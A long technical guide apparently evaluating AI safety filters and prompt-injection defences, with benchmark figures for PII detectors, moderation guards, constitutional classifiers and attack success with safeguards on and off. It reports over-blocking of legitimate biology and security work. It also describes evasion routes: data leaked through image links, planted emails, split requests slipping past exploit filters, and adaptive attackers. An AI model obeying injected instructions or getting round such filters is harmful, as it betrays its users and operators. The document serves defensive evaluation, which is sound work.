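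The shop can measure this itself by filling a copy of the order system with invented customers, running its data-theft attacks with the PII detector off and then on, and counting how many customers' details leak each time. It should also have the invented customers ask for their own details, to check whether the detector distinguishes these legitimate requests from attacks.

### Identification by combined details

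A text can identify someone even after every name and number has been removed. Jathanna cites a finding by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of people in the United States. The share is high because 80 years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,400 combinations, far more than the number of residents in, for example, a postcode area of 10,000 people. If birth dates were spread evenly, about 84% of those residents would be the only person with their combination of birth date and gender.

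Jathanna's software looks for ten such combinations and replaces every field in them, but most detectors judge each item separately. Yashwant and colleagues keep the city, employer and job history in a résumé because the application needs them and a city alone identifies nobody. But only a few people may have driven a forklift for one company in Memphis since 2021. Their scoring counts those details as content to preserve, so it can't measure this risk. In Olivia's ticket, the order number likewise identifies the person to anyone who can open the order database.

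Details revealed over a conversation can also combine to identify someone. A customer might mention a village on Monday, a rare job on Tuesday and a child's school on Friday. *CAMP* (2026) points out that Presidio and similar tools mask each turn separately. In *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Lee, Park and Son propose instead keeping a running record of what has been revealed about each person.

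### Who receives the data

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2004 that privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that suits the setting it came from. She called this contextual integrity. On this view, no type of data is sensitive or harmless in itself. Olivia's address belongs on the courier's screen but not in another customer's chat. She may mention her husband's chemo to the shop to explain why someone will be at home, but the courier has no need to know about it.

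Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, built a benchmark on this idea, with 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones. They marked some items as mandatory, meaning that a redactor should remove them in any setting, and others as contextual. Their R-Score is, in outline:

R-Score = mandatory items covered / (mandatory items + penalties for partly covered contextual items + penalties for wrong redactions)

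Suppose a document has four mandatory items. A detector redacts three of them, half of the fourth, and one harmless word. Its score is 3.5 / (4 + 1), or 0.70. Redacting a contextual item completely or not at all does not change the score, but redacting half of it adds 0.5 to the denominator and lowers the score to 0.64.

The best large models averaged 0.71, Privacy Filter 0.58 and the best GLiNER model 0.47. On a subset of 48 documents, the large models reached 0.81 and the combined choices of 85 human participants scored 0.77.

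The participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some redacted nearly every contextual item and others hardly any. Brynjólfsson and colleagues take this as support for contextual integrity. The results support their division into two classes, but they also show a difficulty with the theory, because knowing the setting won't settle what to redact if people don't share the norms. The R-Score allows either choice on contextual items, so a high score doesn't show that a model judges context well. The benchmark also assumes that the recipient can't combine the text with outside sources, which excludes identification by combined details.

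Designers disagree about whether the detector or the application should decide which details need protecting. Privacy Filter is designed to flag a private person's phone number but not a company's. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags both and leaves the decision to the application. The second design suits the shop better, because the application has a record of who is logged in and the text doesn't include it. The application could use the rule from Yashwant and colleagues in reverse, by comparing each flagged item in an answer with the logged-in customer's own record, letting matches through and holding back the rest.

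## What does filtering the model's responses catch?

A response filter can block forbidden content, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. It can also block leaks and unsafe formatting: system-prompt text, passwords and access keys, links or images that could carry data out, and commands that another program can't safely run. Teams often confuse these two jobs. If the shop's assistant includes a database password in a polite sentence about a parcel, a filter trained on violence and self-harm isn't trained to flag it.

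### Leaks, links and malformed commands

Many leaks and formatting errors have a fixed form, so simple rules can find them:

| Risk | Rule | Harm it misses | Harmless text it may block |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt text | Search the answer for long runs of words from the prompt | A summary in other words | The returns policy, if the prompt contains it |
| Passwords and keys | Search for the shop's own keys and for common key formats | Formats nobody listed | Sample keys in a help page |
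| Links and images | Allow only listed websites | Data written out in the answer itself | A link to a manufacturer's manual |
| Commands for other software | Check against a schema | A valid command for the wrong order | New commands missing from an old schema |

Images need the strictest rule because a browser fetches them without a click. If the address of an image ends in a customer's order number, the server hosting the image receives that number as soon as the answer appears on screen. The shop can prevent this by displaying images only from its own site, which works even if no detector flags the attack.

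A schema lists the fields a command must have and the values each may take. Suppose a refund command needs a sixteen-digit order number and an amount of at most £50. A £500 refund fails the schema check, but a £20 refund on another customer's order passes, so the order tool still needs its access check.

Whether system-prompt text counts as a leak depends on the developer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop users from extracting them. This check would matter much less if the shop kept keys and confidential rules out of the prompt.

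There is little evidence on how well leak and format checks work. Researchers compare response filters on benchmarks that label harmful content, so a good score doesn't show how often a filter stops a leaked key or an unsafe link. Jannawar's tests of system-prompt disclosure measure how often an application reveals its prompt, not how often a filter catches the leak. The shop can gather some of the missing evidence by adding invented keys, outside links and broken commands to a few hundred recorded answers and counting what each rule stops. It should also run the rules on unaltered answers to count false alarms.

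### Judging the answer as well as the question

Teams mostly catch forbidden content with moderation classifiers, which read the question, the answer or both. The choice matters because a malicious prompt often doesn't get a harmful answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had a language model judge whether each of 41,944 answers complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful. All seven models gave a harmful answer to 18 of the prompts, and only one model did so for another 159.

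A filter that blocked every prompt labelled malicious would therefore have stopped a safe answer about 14 times out of 15. Not all of those blocks would be needless, because roughly five in six of the prompts are labelled as prompt injections, which the shop might want to block whether or not they work.

Mishra and colleagues also tested existing guards (classifiers for harmful content) with and without the answer. WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 can read both sides of an exchange:

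| Guard | Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Question only | 6% | 84% |
| WildGuard | Question and answer | 50% | 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Question only | 5% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Question and answer | 17% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on this data | Question and answer | 75% | 88% |

ProtectAI's injection detector had a precision of 8% either way, so an injection detector is a poor substitute for a response filter.

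Precision here also depends on the base rate. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, the retrained guard's precision would fall to between 7% and 8%, and WildGuard's to about 3%. The labels are uncertain too. One person marked 103 of 1,050 answers as harmful and another marked 161 of the same answers, so a filter that agreed perfectly with one of them would disagree with the other on at least 58 answers.

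### Whole answers and streams

An application can hold the whole answer until a filter has checked it, or stream the text as the model writes it and stop when the filter flags something. At 40 tokens a second, holding a 300-token answer makes the customer wait 7.5 seconds. Streaming avoids that wait, but the customer has already read whatever appeared before the filter stopped it. Holding back only the latest 20 tokens delays the text by half a second and keeps most of the protection of holding the whole answer.

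Harm usually becomes visible early in an answer. Mishra and colleagues cut the answers short and found that, with only the first 30% of the text, their retrained classifiers reached about 85–95% of their score on the full answer. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Answers that begin safely and turn harmful later are harder to detect.

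*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a small guard for streamed answers. The guard reads the question and gives each token of the answer a harm score between 0 and 1. It flags the answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. For example, scores of 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.71 and 0.80 would stop the answer at the fifth token. The 0.72 alone isn't enough, so one odd word is less likely to cut off a harmless answer. On one data-centre graphics processor, the guard takes about 24 milliseconds to score the next token of 64 answers at once, fast enough for a model that writes 40 tokens a second.

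A streaming guard can learn to judge the question and largely ignore the answer. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, about 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so a guard could identify most of them from the question alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same question, but one was safe throughout and the other turned harmful partway. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

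Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers, pairing safe and harmful replies to the same question. The released guard averages the weights of the original and the retrained copy, which raises its benchmark score but loses some of the correction from retraining. In an earlier round of this work, the retrained copy caught 72.6% of answers that turned harmful partway and scored 76.3 on the benchmark, while the averaged guard caught 47.6% and scored 81.0. A team that chooses a streaming guard by its benchmark score could easily pick one that is worse at stopping a harmful answer in time.

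### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks are the best-documented example from a large developer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. The team used a language model to write training examples for each rule, then trained one classifier to read questions and another to read answers as the model generated them.

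The best-known results come from two different versions:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | About 183 active participants, an estimated 4,720 hours | 5,681 automated attempts of kinds absent from training |
| Outcome | No report got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten target questions | Blocked over 95%, against 14% without the classifiers |
| Harmless use | Refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points |
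| Extra computing | Not practical to deploy | 23.7% |

The long human test is therefore weak evidence for the version a company could practically run. The 0.38 percentage points are also just 19 of 5,000 conversations, and the later version covered only chemical weapons.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human test. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model's safety training alone, 2% with the question classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The question classifier thus stopped most of the attacks that got past the safety training, and the answer classifier stopped about three quarters of the rest.

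One participant appeared to have answers to all ten questions, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error. The application had kept sending up to 128 tokens of text after the classifier flagged an answer. A test that scores only the classifier would miss this failure, so the shop should check what reaches the customer's screen.

### Reading the exchange as a whole

Some answers look harmless unless you also read the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with one exchange classifier, which checks each new part of the answer together with the question. To compare four systems, they paid people to attack them and seek answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions,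 each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

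The final system saves most of its computing by starting with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. Averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from triggering it. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

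These scores can be negative, so a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give 0.65, which is lower than the probe's score but still positive. The mixture works because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. As with the activation-based injection detectors, the shop can't add a probe to a model it rents, though its provider can.

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on only one discovery, which is weak evidence. If the system were no better than the older pair and each query had the same chance of success, a result this good would occur about one time in seven. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The two-classifier system in the third row had also withstood its paid testers, but experts outside that programme later broke it with substantial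 effort and automated tools.

The low refusal rate is better established, because it comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the filter ran without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own table gives 0.073% for the older design, which is a fairer comparison and makes the improvement much smaller. The 0.05% isn't a false-positive rate, because some of the refusals were presumably correct. The saving in computing is large. If the older pair added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add less than 1%.

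### Open guards on questions and answers

A team that can't use Anthropic's filters can choose among many open guards, but scores on questions are a poor guide to scores on answers. Lenin and colleagues collected results for both. The table gives average F1 (out of 100) on seven sets of questions and six sets of answers:

| Guard | Parameters | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 88.9 | 82.5 |
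| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 72.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 billion | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.5 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | Answers only | 83.6 |

PolyGuard-Qwen beats WildGuard on questions but falls more than eight points behind it on answers. HaloGuard 2.0, a much smaller model, ties for first place and scores an answer as it streams, while Qwen3Guard-Gen needs the whole answer first. But Lenin and colleagues built HaloGuard and used its errors on these same six benchmarks to create part of its second training set. They excluded the test items, and choosing the thresholds on half of the data lowered its score only to 83.3. Neither step removes the advantage of training on the kinds of answer in the test, so the tie is not reliable evidence that HaloGuard would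 be among the best on other answers.

The other guards' scores come from their developers' or competitors' reports. Oblakov and colleagues ran fifteen guards in one setup, which provides a partial check. Seven of those guards also appear in HaloGuard's comparison. On the answers in Aegis 2.0, a benchmark from NVIDIA, six scored within about three points of their scores in that comparison, and Shieldstral scored about six points lower. Oblakov and colleagues gave the guards each answer without its question, so the question seems to add little on this benchmark, although other differences between the setups may have hidden its effect.

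A filter's average score can also obscure whether it misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones. With the same thresholds, HaloGuard missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. On Aegis 2.0, it missed 8% of the harmful answers and flagged 27% of the harmless ones. Across all six sets, it flagged 14.3% of harmless answers. That is nearly 300 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's final system refused, but the sets contain many borderline answers on dangerous topics, and Anthropic's filter covers only a few kinds of weapon. The shop can't use either rate to predict how many of its answers about parcels a filter would block.

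Some of these errors may come from the benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and attributed 19% at least partly to wrong labels and 18% to disagreements about policy. Genuine false alarms include harmless uses of words such as "shoot" for photography. Teaching a guard that borderline answers are safe can reduce false alarms but also make it miss more harmful answers. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers without adding matching harmful ones, the false-positive rate halved but recall fell by 17 percentage points.

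Guards can also be much weaker outside English. A multilingual version of HaloGuard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. On Russian answers, Oblakov and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version missed 26% and Llama Guard 4 missed 69%. The Russian set contains only about 60 harmful answers, so the margins of error exceed ten points, but the gap between the two guards is too large to be due to chance.

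### After a flag

When a response filter flags an answer, the application can refuse, rewrite the answer or pass the request to another model. Refusing is simple but leaves the customer without an answer. Rewriting can save the useful part, but the new text needs checking too. If the answer is streamed, rewriting also can't undo what the customer has already read.

Anthropic passes many flagged requests to another model. At the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and that the application would notify the user. After a false alarm, the user then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. The method is safe only if the older model's answers to the same requests can't cause serious harm.

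The shop could send flagged conversations to a person or to a model without access to customer records. Either way, the replacement answer has to reflect any action the assistant has already taken with its tools. If the assistant has issued a refund and the filter replaces its message with a refusal, the customer will ask for the refund again.

### Safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how these designs work in a current product. Both are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is the public version and Mythos 5.1 has looser filters for vetted users. For cybersecurity, a probe screens all of Fable's traffic, and a classifier then helps decide whether to block what the probe flags. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 takes over after a block.

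Coverage measures how much of the harmful activity in a test set the filters flag. Fable 5.1's filters reached the top of Anthropic's scale, so this test can no longer measure improvements in later versions. The filters deliberately allow some activities that could help an attacker. For example, users can search source code for weaknesses, because defenders usually have that code. The filters block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more, although Anthropic acknowledges that some of those requests are innocent.

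To measure false alarms, Anthropic had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions in a sample of cybersecurity traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cybersecurity. Part of this over-blocking is an intentional "safety margin", Anthropic's term for blocking some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

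The width of that margin can matter more than the design of the filter. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions at most, compared with 0.05% of queries for the weapons filter on Sonnet 4.5. The gap is probably too wide to be explained by sessions containing several queries. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that new rules and retraining had cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85%. The drop was largest for everyday health questions, while professional work in fields such as virology still triggered the filter. Anthropic says a later cybersecurity classifier caused routine coding to be flagged more often.

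Robustness tests measure whether the filters still work when someone tries to bypass them. In Anthropic's own test, an automated attacker had 400 calls per task, learned when a filter had blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. The security company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 mixed questions, whose answers have both good and bad uses. It got useful information on two of the mixed questions and none of the harmful ones, which puts the 95% upper limit on its success rate for similar harmful questions at about 3%. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak, but describes breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, "though not impossible".

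### Completed actions and ordinary-looking answers

A filter that reads only the answer can't undo a completed tool call, such as the one that forwarded the order history in the earlier example. HaloGuard 2.0 covers tool calls only if they appear as text in the answer, so the shop would need a separate check on proposed calls.

Some harmful answers contain nothing forbidden. For example, a planted email could make a shop's assistant tell a customer to return a parcel to the wrong address. The answer would be polite and correctly formatted, and a moderation classifier would correctly label it harmless under its own definition. Only a comparison with the shop's records would reveal the error. The shop can automate this check by taking addresses, prices and refund amounts from its database instead of from the model's text.

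The same difficulty appears in the tests of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software weakness) and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that one was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had made requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, while requests that stated the overall goal triggered the filters. Four of the ten produced a working exploit, each time with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done as well without Fable's help. Running the second model alone could test this.

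To stop those answers, a stricter response filter would also have to block the ordinary programming help that each one contained. Detecting such a pattern requires comparing many requests over time, which is one reason Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days. The shop would have to weigh the same practice against its customers' privacy.

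## How much protection do the filters add when attackers keep trying?

The clearest way to measure what a filter adds is to run the same attacks with the filter off and then on. Anthropic publishes such comparisons in its system cards, the documents it releases with each model to describe its tests, and VentureBeat has reported two of them. In a browser, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

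Both pairs of figures match the system cards, but they seem to describe very different filters, one that stops almost everything and one that stops about a quarter. Much of the gap arises because the browser figures are shares of attempts, while the other two are shares of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts worked.

### Safeguards off and on

The table gives both counts for computer use (operating a computer by mouse and keyboard), coding and browsing. The figures come from the system cards for Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026), Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, May) and Opus 5 (Anthropic, July). In every row the model reasons in writing before it acts.

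| Test | Model | Attempts that worked, off | Attempts that worked, on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
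| | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| Browser, 10 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 8.5% | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, the safeguards cut successful attempts by 98% in the browser, 70% in coding and 28% in computer use, so no single figure describes how much protection they add.

In computer use, the safeguards did not measurably reduce the number of scenarios a persistent attacker could break on Opus 4.8. About 200 of 2,800 attempts succeeded without the safeguards, across seven of the 14 scenarios, and about 143 succeeded with them, across eight. Anthropic attributes the extra scenario to a single success in 200 attempts, up from zero, so that increase is noise. But the same test covered four models, each with and without written reasoning, and the safeguards coincided with more broken scenarios in five of those eight comparisons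 and fewer in none. Each scenario accounts for seven percentage points, so a small benefit could go undetected.

### Where repeated attempts pay off

Attackers broke fewer scenarios than the formula for repeated attempts predicts, which assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of working. For Opus 4.8 in the browser without safeguards, they broke 63% of scenarios after ten attempts, while the formula predicts 98%. For coding with safeguards, they broke 37.5% after 200 attempts, while the formula again predicts 98%.

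So attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others, however long the attacker keeps trying. A filter can then lower the average success rate a lot without making many more scenarios safe from repeated attempts. Suppose an attack on the shop's refund tool works 60% of the time, and a filter cuts that to 10%. The filter blocks five out of six attacks that would have succeeded, but an attacker with 20 independent tries still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

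Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets instead of retrying one. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If 0.5% of the agents that read it obeyed, the attacker would control about five of them.

However, Anthropic calls its coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive, because the attacker trains on the test scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and each attempt raises the chance that somebody notices. The shop can take only partial reassurance from this, because anyone can open a chat with its assistant, ask about a parcel and watch how it treats an email they sent earlier.

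### How hard the attackers tried

A success rate also depends on the attacker, and the tests in the table used different ones. The 78.6% in computer use and the 0% for Opus 4.6 in coding both come from tests with Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, but the computer-use test used a stronger version. Anthropic had obtained it because Opus 4.5 resisted every attack by the old one. The older version also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 in computer use. VentureBeat contrasts the 78.6% with the coding result and wrongly describes the attacks as the same.

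By May, Shade could no longer break the latest models in coding, so Anthropic had Gray Swan train a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6 and older models. Within 200 attempts, the new attacker broke 60% of the coding scenarios on Opus 4.7 and 57.5% on Opus 4.8. The new table doesn't include Opus 4.6, but its 0% attack success rate in coding in February was probably due as much to the attacker's limits as to the model's strength.

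In the browser test, professional red-teamers searched for attacks that worked on Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then replayed those attacks on the other models. The attacks were therefore adaptive against Opus 4.7 but static against Opus 4.8, although VentureBeat describes the 31.5% as the work of an attacker who adapted in real time. Nothing in the description of the test suggests that the red-teamers were also trying to beat the safeguards. The filters therefore had their most impressive result in the test where attackers had the least opportunity to work around them.

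In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. A filter will therefore probably give no more protection than it shows in tests with replayed attacks.

Even for replayed attacks, the finding that none succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser comes from only 129 scenarios. If those were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios that such attacks could break would be 2.3%.

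Anthropic also had people attack its models live in a one-week contest it ran with Gray Swan. Experts competed for prizes across 12 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. The Claude models ran without their extra safeguards, so the contest measured the models alone. The shop would most like to see results from skilled people adapting their attacks while the safeguards are running, but those are missing.

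### What "safeguards" includes

The safeguards differ between system cards. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic mainly describes classifiers that look for injections and warn the model, which then decides how to respond. For Opus 4.8, it describes probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activations. The coding and computer-use tests of Opus 5 use only probes, which check each tool result before the model acts on it. The browser test of Opus 5 uses "auto mode", which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run.

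The coding result for Opus 5 is therefore the closest the table comes to testing an injection detector alone. The share of attempts that succeeded fell by about two thirds, from 0.56% to 0.18%. The drop to 0% in the browser came from the detector and the tool-call classifier together, and Anthropic doesn't report how much each contributed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* notes that the 0% holds only with auto mode switched on.

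Both cards test Opus 4.8 on the same 129 scenarios, so its results allow a rough comparison of the two sets of browser safeguards. With written reasoning, attackers broke five scenarios under the May safeguards and one under auto mode. Without it, they broke none under the May safeguards and one under auto mode. The totals, five failures against two over 258 runs each, are only weak evidence that auto mode is better.

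Small differences elsewhere need the same caution. In the coding test, attackers broke 13 of 40 scenarios on Opus 5 with reasoning and 8 of 40 in a run labelled as having no reasoning. Anthropic later disclosed that Gray Swan had mislabelled such runs and that the model had been reasoning in them too. The two set-ups were therefore similar, and a gap of five scenarios can arise without any change to the filters.

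Training the model can reduce attack success more than adding filters does. Without filters, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.03% on Opus 4.8 to 0.56% on Opus 5 in coding, and from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use. In both settings, Opus 5 without filters had a lower attack success rate than Opus 4.8 with them. Part of this gain may come from Gray Swan training its attacker on older models, which makes the attacks better suited to those models.

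Filters helped more in the browser tests. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 failed to resist 29.7% of the attacks, compared with 5.9% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. With auto mode on, none of the attacks on Mythos 5 worked. A filter can therefore protect a new model that is less resistant to attacks than its predecessor, at least against known attacks.

A team should also check which of these numbers applies to its own product. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and developers who use the model through its programming interface don't get those safeguards. If the shop builds its product that way, its starting point is the rate in the "off" column, and it has to add its own filters.

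### Figures from other developers

OpenAI, Google and Meta publish much less that a team could compare with these results. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat compared their documents with the Opus 4.8 card. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4-thinking, had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that fail, the share that succeed rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The score covers only known attacks on connectors and does not compare results with safeguards on and off. OpenAI's GPT-Red results also concern the resistance of its models.

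Google claimed that Gemini 3 resisted injections better but gave no rate. Meta published a comparison for two guardrails, Prompt Guard 2 (the injection detector from earlier sections) and AlignmentCheck (which audits what the agent is doing). Together they cut attack success on AgentDojo's 97 tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. That is a tenfold reduction, but it was measured on a public benchmark and, again, only for two defenses combined.

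The best comparison across developers comes from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which it built with model developers and two government bodies, one British and one American. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI agents, then takes attacks that worked on several models and replays them on others. The attackers aim to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data, deleting files or sending money. The table shows an attacker's chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

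| Model | July version (28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks) | September version (37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not yet released | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not reported | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Not reported |

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between the two versions although the model was the same, so a team can compare models within a column but not across columns. Results also depend on whether a model took part in the contests that supplied the attacks, because contestants tailor their attacks to the models they are trying to break. Anthropic now leaves models that took part out of its results.

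The benchmark shows how well models resist injections, but it reveals little about what filters add. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards aimed at injections, and tested the other companies' models in their public versions, which may or may not include filters. In September it left Anthropic's cybersecurity and biology filters running, and these switched 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. The switch made no visible difference to how often runs failed (one of 1,653 with a switch, four of 5,471 without), but a moderate difference would be hard to see with so few failures.

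Computer use was again the most vulnerable setting. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in computer use, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, so all these figures describe its predecessors. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the Fable 5.2 system card.

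### Adding a second filter

Auto mode puts two filters in the attacker's way, and many teams do the same with whatever detectors they can get. How much the second one helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first:

attacks that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose one filter misses 20% of attacks and a second misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 30% of the attacks that get past the first, so 6% get past both. If the second misses every attack the first one misses, 20% get past both and the second filter adds no protection. If it misses 60% of the attacks the first one misses, 12% get past both.

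Two detectors trained on the same public prompt sets will probably miss many of the same attacks. A team should therefore test the second filter on the attacks that the first one missed, and multiply by that miss rate rather than the 30% that a filter misses on a whole attack library.

Anthropic argues that its two layers fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Checking different things should help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. For example, both layers could miss a planted request to change a delivery address, because the request resembles ordinary customer mail and the resulting tool call resembles routine work.

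The published totals aren't enough to determine how much each layer contributes. Auto mode reduced successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from roughly 400 to one, so it let through about 0.25% of those that would otherwise have worked. Two independent layers that each let through 5% would produce that result, but so would one layer that let through 0.25% and another that stopped nothing.

False alarms add up as well. Suppose the shop's first detector flags 1% of harmless tool outputs, as before, and a second flags 2%. If the application blocks whatever either one flags, and their false alarms are independent, it blocks 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%. On the shop's day of 10,000 outputs, ten of them injected, the options compare like this:

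| | First detector alone | Either may block, independent misses | Either may block, same misses | Both must agree, independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections caught, of 10 | 8 | 9.4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| False alarms | 100 | 298 | 298 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7% | 3% | 3% | 74% |

In the better case, the second detector catches 1.4 more injections a day but raises 198 more false alarms. With 3.5 tool outputs per task, false alarms would interrupt about 10% of harmless tasks, up from about 3.5%. Requiring both detectors to agree removes nearly all false alarms but lets through more than twice as many attacks as the first detector alone.

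The model is also a layer of defense, and its errors can overlap with a filter's in the same way. If a detector catches only attacks the model would have resisted anyway, it prevents no harm, however high its detection rate.

### Detection or limits by design

Some security specialists argue that detection can't serve as a security boundary, a line that attackers can't cross however often they try. They would rather limit what the agent can reach. VentureBeat takes this view of the Opus 4.6 results and recommends restricting an agent's access and range of actions and requiring human approval for risky steps. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* expresses doubt that safeguards close the gap left by a less robust model, because safeguards are a patch applied at deployment.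 The usual reply is that filters measurably reduce the risk and cost little.

The numbers support the first claim. Attackers succeed in 57.1% of computer-use scenarios and 3.9% of browser scenarios, so the protection is not a boundary in either setting. The zero for Opus 5 comes from replayed attacks, so it does not show that adaptive attackers would fail. Still, a 98% cut in successful browser attacks is a large benefit, even if adaptive attackers would shrink it.

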